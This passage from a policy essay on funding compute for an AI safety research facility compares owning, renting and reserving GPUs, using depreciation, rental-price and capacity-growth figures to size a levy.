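A tax on power connections would do less damage than a tax on chips, at least for a few years, because the number of connections can't change quickly. A Harberger licence might work for connections that companies have reserved but not yet used. If a company names a price of $20 million for its place in the queue, a 2.5% tax costs it $500,000 a year, and a rival that is ready to build can buy the place at that price. Once the site has a data centre, forced sale becomes a bad idea again, because losing the connection would make the building useless.

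### How long chips last

Chips rarely wear out. Google Cloud retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. At the NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. At the H100 rate, the example facility would replace about 82 chips a year. That rate is only a rough guide because it comes from 608 chips over less than five months.

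What ends a chip's useful life is a better chip. Singh, in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*, puts the typical life of AI hardware at about five years, and Meta uses 5.5 for most of its servers. The investor Michael Burry thinks such figures are too long, and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. (Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years in which its owner expects to use it.)

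The assumed lifetime of the machines strongly affects the yearly budget. When Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to 5.5 years, its depreciation for 2025 fell by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Chips bought for $500 million cost $125 million a year over four years, but $91 million a year over 5.5. An operator under pressure to keep the levy low could choose the longer life, then find in year five that it had too little money for new machines. The levy's outside evaluators should check the assumed lifetime.

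Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that depreciation is based on what the owner paid, while the next machines may cost more or less. He suggests considering two other costs: what it would take to buy the same amount of useful work today, and what the owner has to spend to keep its position against competitors. These two costs are very different for safety compute.

The same work gets cheaper as chips improve. On Epoch AI's index of capacity to run AI agents, a GB300 rates eight times as high as an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the research. When Epoch AI checked this with a real model, the GB300 achieved only about half of its rated performance. The similar B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, against $6.53 for an H200 in figures that Sen reported at about the same time in *Elon Musk's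 SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Even if a B300 did only four times as much as an H200, the same work would cost about 40% as much. That saving alone is not enough to keep up with the developers, because they are buying the better chips too.

### What an owned hour costs

The largest cost of owning is the machine and its share of the building. Epoch AI puts the cost of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre at $35 billion for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. Over five years of 8,760 hours each, that comes to $1.14 an hour. Electricity, staff and repairs might add an assumed $0.60, for a total of $1.74. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for 14 cents of the $0.60.

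The $50,000 could be too high, because it includes buildings that will outlast the chips, or too low, because a buyer of 10,000 chips can't get Amazon's prices. Mark Zuckerberg recently put Meta's cost at roughly $15 billion a gigawatt, less than half of New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, though the two figures may not cover the same equipment. At Zuckerberg's figure, an hour on an owned chip would cost about $1.14 in total.

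SMM reported a Chinese quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server of a kind that rents for up to 85,000 yuan a month. At that top rent, the income would cover the purchase price in 40 months, before electricity and staff, leaving 20 months of profit if the server lasts five years. SMM cautions that a single quote is weak evidence about the market.

An owner pays $1.74 for every hour, whether or not the chip is used, while someone who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used. At a rent of $4 an hour, owning is cheaper if the chip is in use more than 44% of the time (1.74 ÷ 4). If rents fall by 25% a year, the average rent over five years is $2.44, and the break-even rises to 71%.

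| H100 rents over five years | Break-even use if rents start at $4 | Break-even use if rents start at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 44% | 64% |
| Fall 25% a year | 71% | Owning never pays |
| Jump 35% after the first year, then stay level | 34% | 50% |

Borrowing the money at 5% interest would add about 18 cents an hour and raise the first figure in the table from 44% to 48%. Selling the chips for a fifth of their price after five years would save about 23 cents an hour, but that saving is uncertain because the market for used AI chips is small and prices swing with shortages.

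The work planned for the example facility takes up 63% of its hours. That is well above the break-even share at a rental price of $4, but just below it at October's actual price of $2.74. Whether to own or rent therefore depends mostly on future rental prices, and the evidence on those is mixed.

Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that customers renewing multiyear rentals of its older Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Nvidia has an interest in publicising this, but other data also shows that old chips are holding their value. Asianet Newsable reported that rents for every chip model Andreessen Horowitz tracked were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years.

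But SpaceX recently cut the price of its smaller Blackwell clusters from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen. It was also offering about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour, after Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew its lease. If prices fell that much every year, buying chips today would be an expensive mistake.

The break-even applies to each chip separately. Some of the facility's chips would have interpretability work all year, and others would be busy only in the ten weeks or so before major releases, or 19% of the time. For the second group, renting is cheaper than owning until the rental price in those weeks goes above $9 an hour. So even if the average chip is busy enough to justify owning, the operator shouldn't buy all 10,000.

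An owner can also earn money from idle chips. The planned work leaves 32 million GPU-hours a year free. If the facility rented out half of those at $2.74 each, it would take in about $44 million a year. The real figure would be lower, because customers pay less for a service the operator can interrupt when an urgent test arrives. The operator would also have to keep these customers off any machines that hold a developer's weights.

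### Reserving chips, and losing access to them

Reserving falls between renting and owning. The customer pays for a fixed number of chips for months or years, whether it uses them or not, so the contract price can be compared with the $1.74 an hour that owning costs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Reserving was slightly cheaper than owning at the October price, but by March owning was clearly cheaper for a chip needed for five years. If contracts now cost about $2.74, owning is cheaper unless the contract price falls by more than about 23% a year, or 19% with interest included.

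Contracts of less than three months are useful for peaks in demand, but the chips offered on these terms can sell out first. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early in 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Contracts of four or five years go mainly to AI companies that reserve very large blocks, often 24,000 GB300s or more, and that also influence the cluster's design. The example facility would be a small customer in that market and probably have to accept a standard design.

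Providers use long contracts as security for loans of the same length. If a funder reserves chips for five years, its payments largely cover the cost of the machines, and it bears most of the risk that they become obsolete. But the provider keeps the chips at the end and earns a return that SemiAnalysis puts in the teens. At a return of 15%, the $50,000 chip would cost $2.30 an hour, against $1.92 for a government that borrows at 5%. For 10,000 chips, the difference is about $34 million a year. A public owner doesn't save all of this, because taxpayers or levy payers take on the risk that investors were paid to bear.

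Reserving makes sense for a facility that has no site, or that wants to move to new chips every three years. It also lets researchers start sooner if the provider's machines are already running. A contract doesn't fully protect against price rises, though, because the price is renegotiated at each renewal. If contracts at $2 an hour were renewed at twice the price, 10,000 chips would cost $350 million a year instead of $175 million. The owner of the same chips would still pay about $153 million plus interest.

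Suppliers can also refuse to renew a rental agreement. Elon Musk said that SpaceX's agreements are relatively short and that either side can end them, Sen reported. SpaceX also rents to companies whose chatbots compete with its own, Grok. A team that tested Grok on SpaceX's chips would depend on the company it was testing. The same conflict can arise with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop models and rent out chips. Independent cloud companies avoid this conflict, but some need Nvidia's financial support to buy their equipment, according to Observer, and a long contract offers little protection if the provider goes bankrupt. Owning the machines removes the risk that a supplier will end the agreement or go bankrupt.

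A sensible plan would have the facility own 5,000 chips for steady work, reserve most of the rest on contracts that end at different times, and rent a few more for busy weeks. The owned half would cost about $84 million a year including interest. Even if the other half cost $4 per chip per hour all year, the total would be $259 million, or $91 million less than the levy raises. The operator could also buy 1,000 chips a year instead of 5,000 at once. Each purchase would cost around $50 million, and the facility would never have to replace all its own chips in the same year.

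### Paying for growth

A facility that only replaces its machines falls behind, which is a reason not to cut the levy by the $91 million. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A fixed cluster that held 1% of the agent capacity at the start would have held about 0.2% a year later.

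The true growth was probably between 4.2-fold and 5.1-fold, and Epoch AI expects it to slow. Much of it came from a single change of chip generation, and the next change, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Rubin chips, should increase the capacity of each chip about 2.2-fold. The figures measure the hardware's theoretical capacity, so growth in practice may differ. Even if capacity only doubled each year, the cluster's share would fall to 0.5% after one year and 0.25% after two.

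The example facility starts at much less than 1%. The chip company Broadcom shipped computing power equal to that of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The facility's 10,000 H100s would be 0.5% of that one supplier's shipments for the quarter.

Some safety work, such as a test with fixed tasks and a fixed token limit, needs the same amount of compute however many chips developers buy. Interpretability work would need more as training runs grow if it takes a fixed share of the compute used to train each model, as assumed earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, tools that take 7.5 million H100-hours per model this year would take 37.5 million next year. Four frontier models would then need 150 million, far more than the facility's 87.6 million. Researchers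 might find methods that need less compute, but a funder shouldn't rely on that.

The levy therefore has to cover replacement and growth as well as this year's costs. Because the levy's total is fixed, the review of capacity every two years has to set a target for growth. If the review doubles the facility's capacity and the cost of the same computing power has fallen by 30% since the last review, the levy has to rise by 40%, from $350 million to $490 million. That is just under the $500 million maximum suggested earlier.

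The target should be in H100-equivalents instead of GPU-hours. Otherwise, an operator could meet its legal duty by supplying 87.6 million hours a year on ageing machines while its researchers fell further behind.

Owning the chips gives researchers no more right to test a closed model than renting them does, though a developer might agree to lend its weights if the cluster is secure and has no other customers. Without access to closed models, the facility would be limited to open ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open models are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. They are close enough for a lot of useful research, but researchers could not test a closed model that a developer is about to release. The operator should secure access, by contract or by law, before it commits $250 million to chips.
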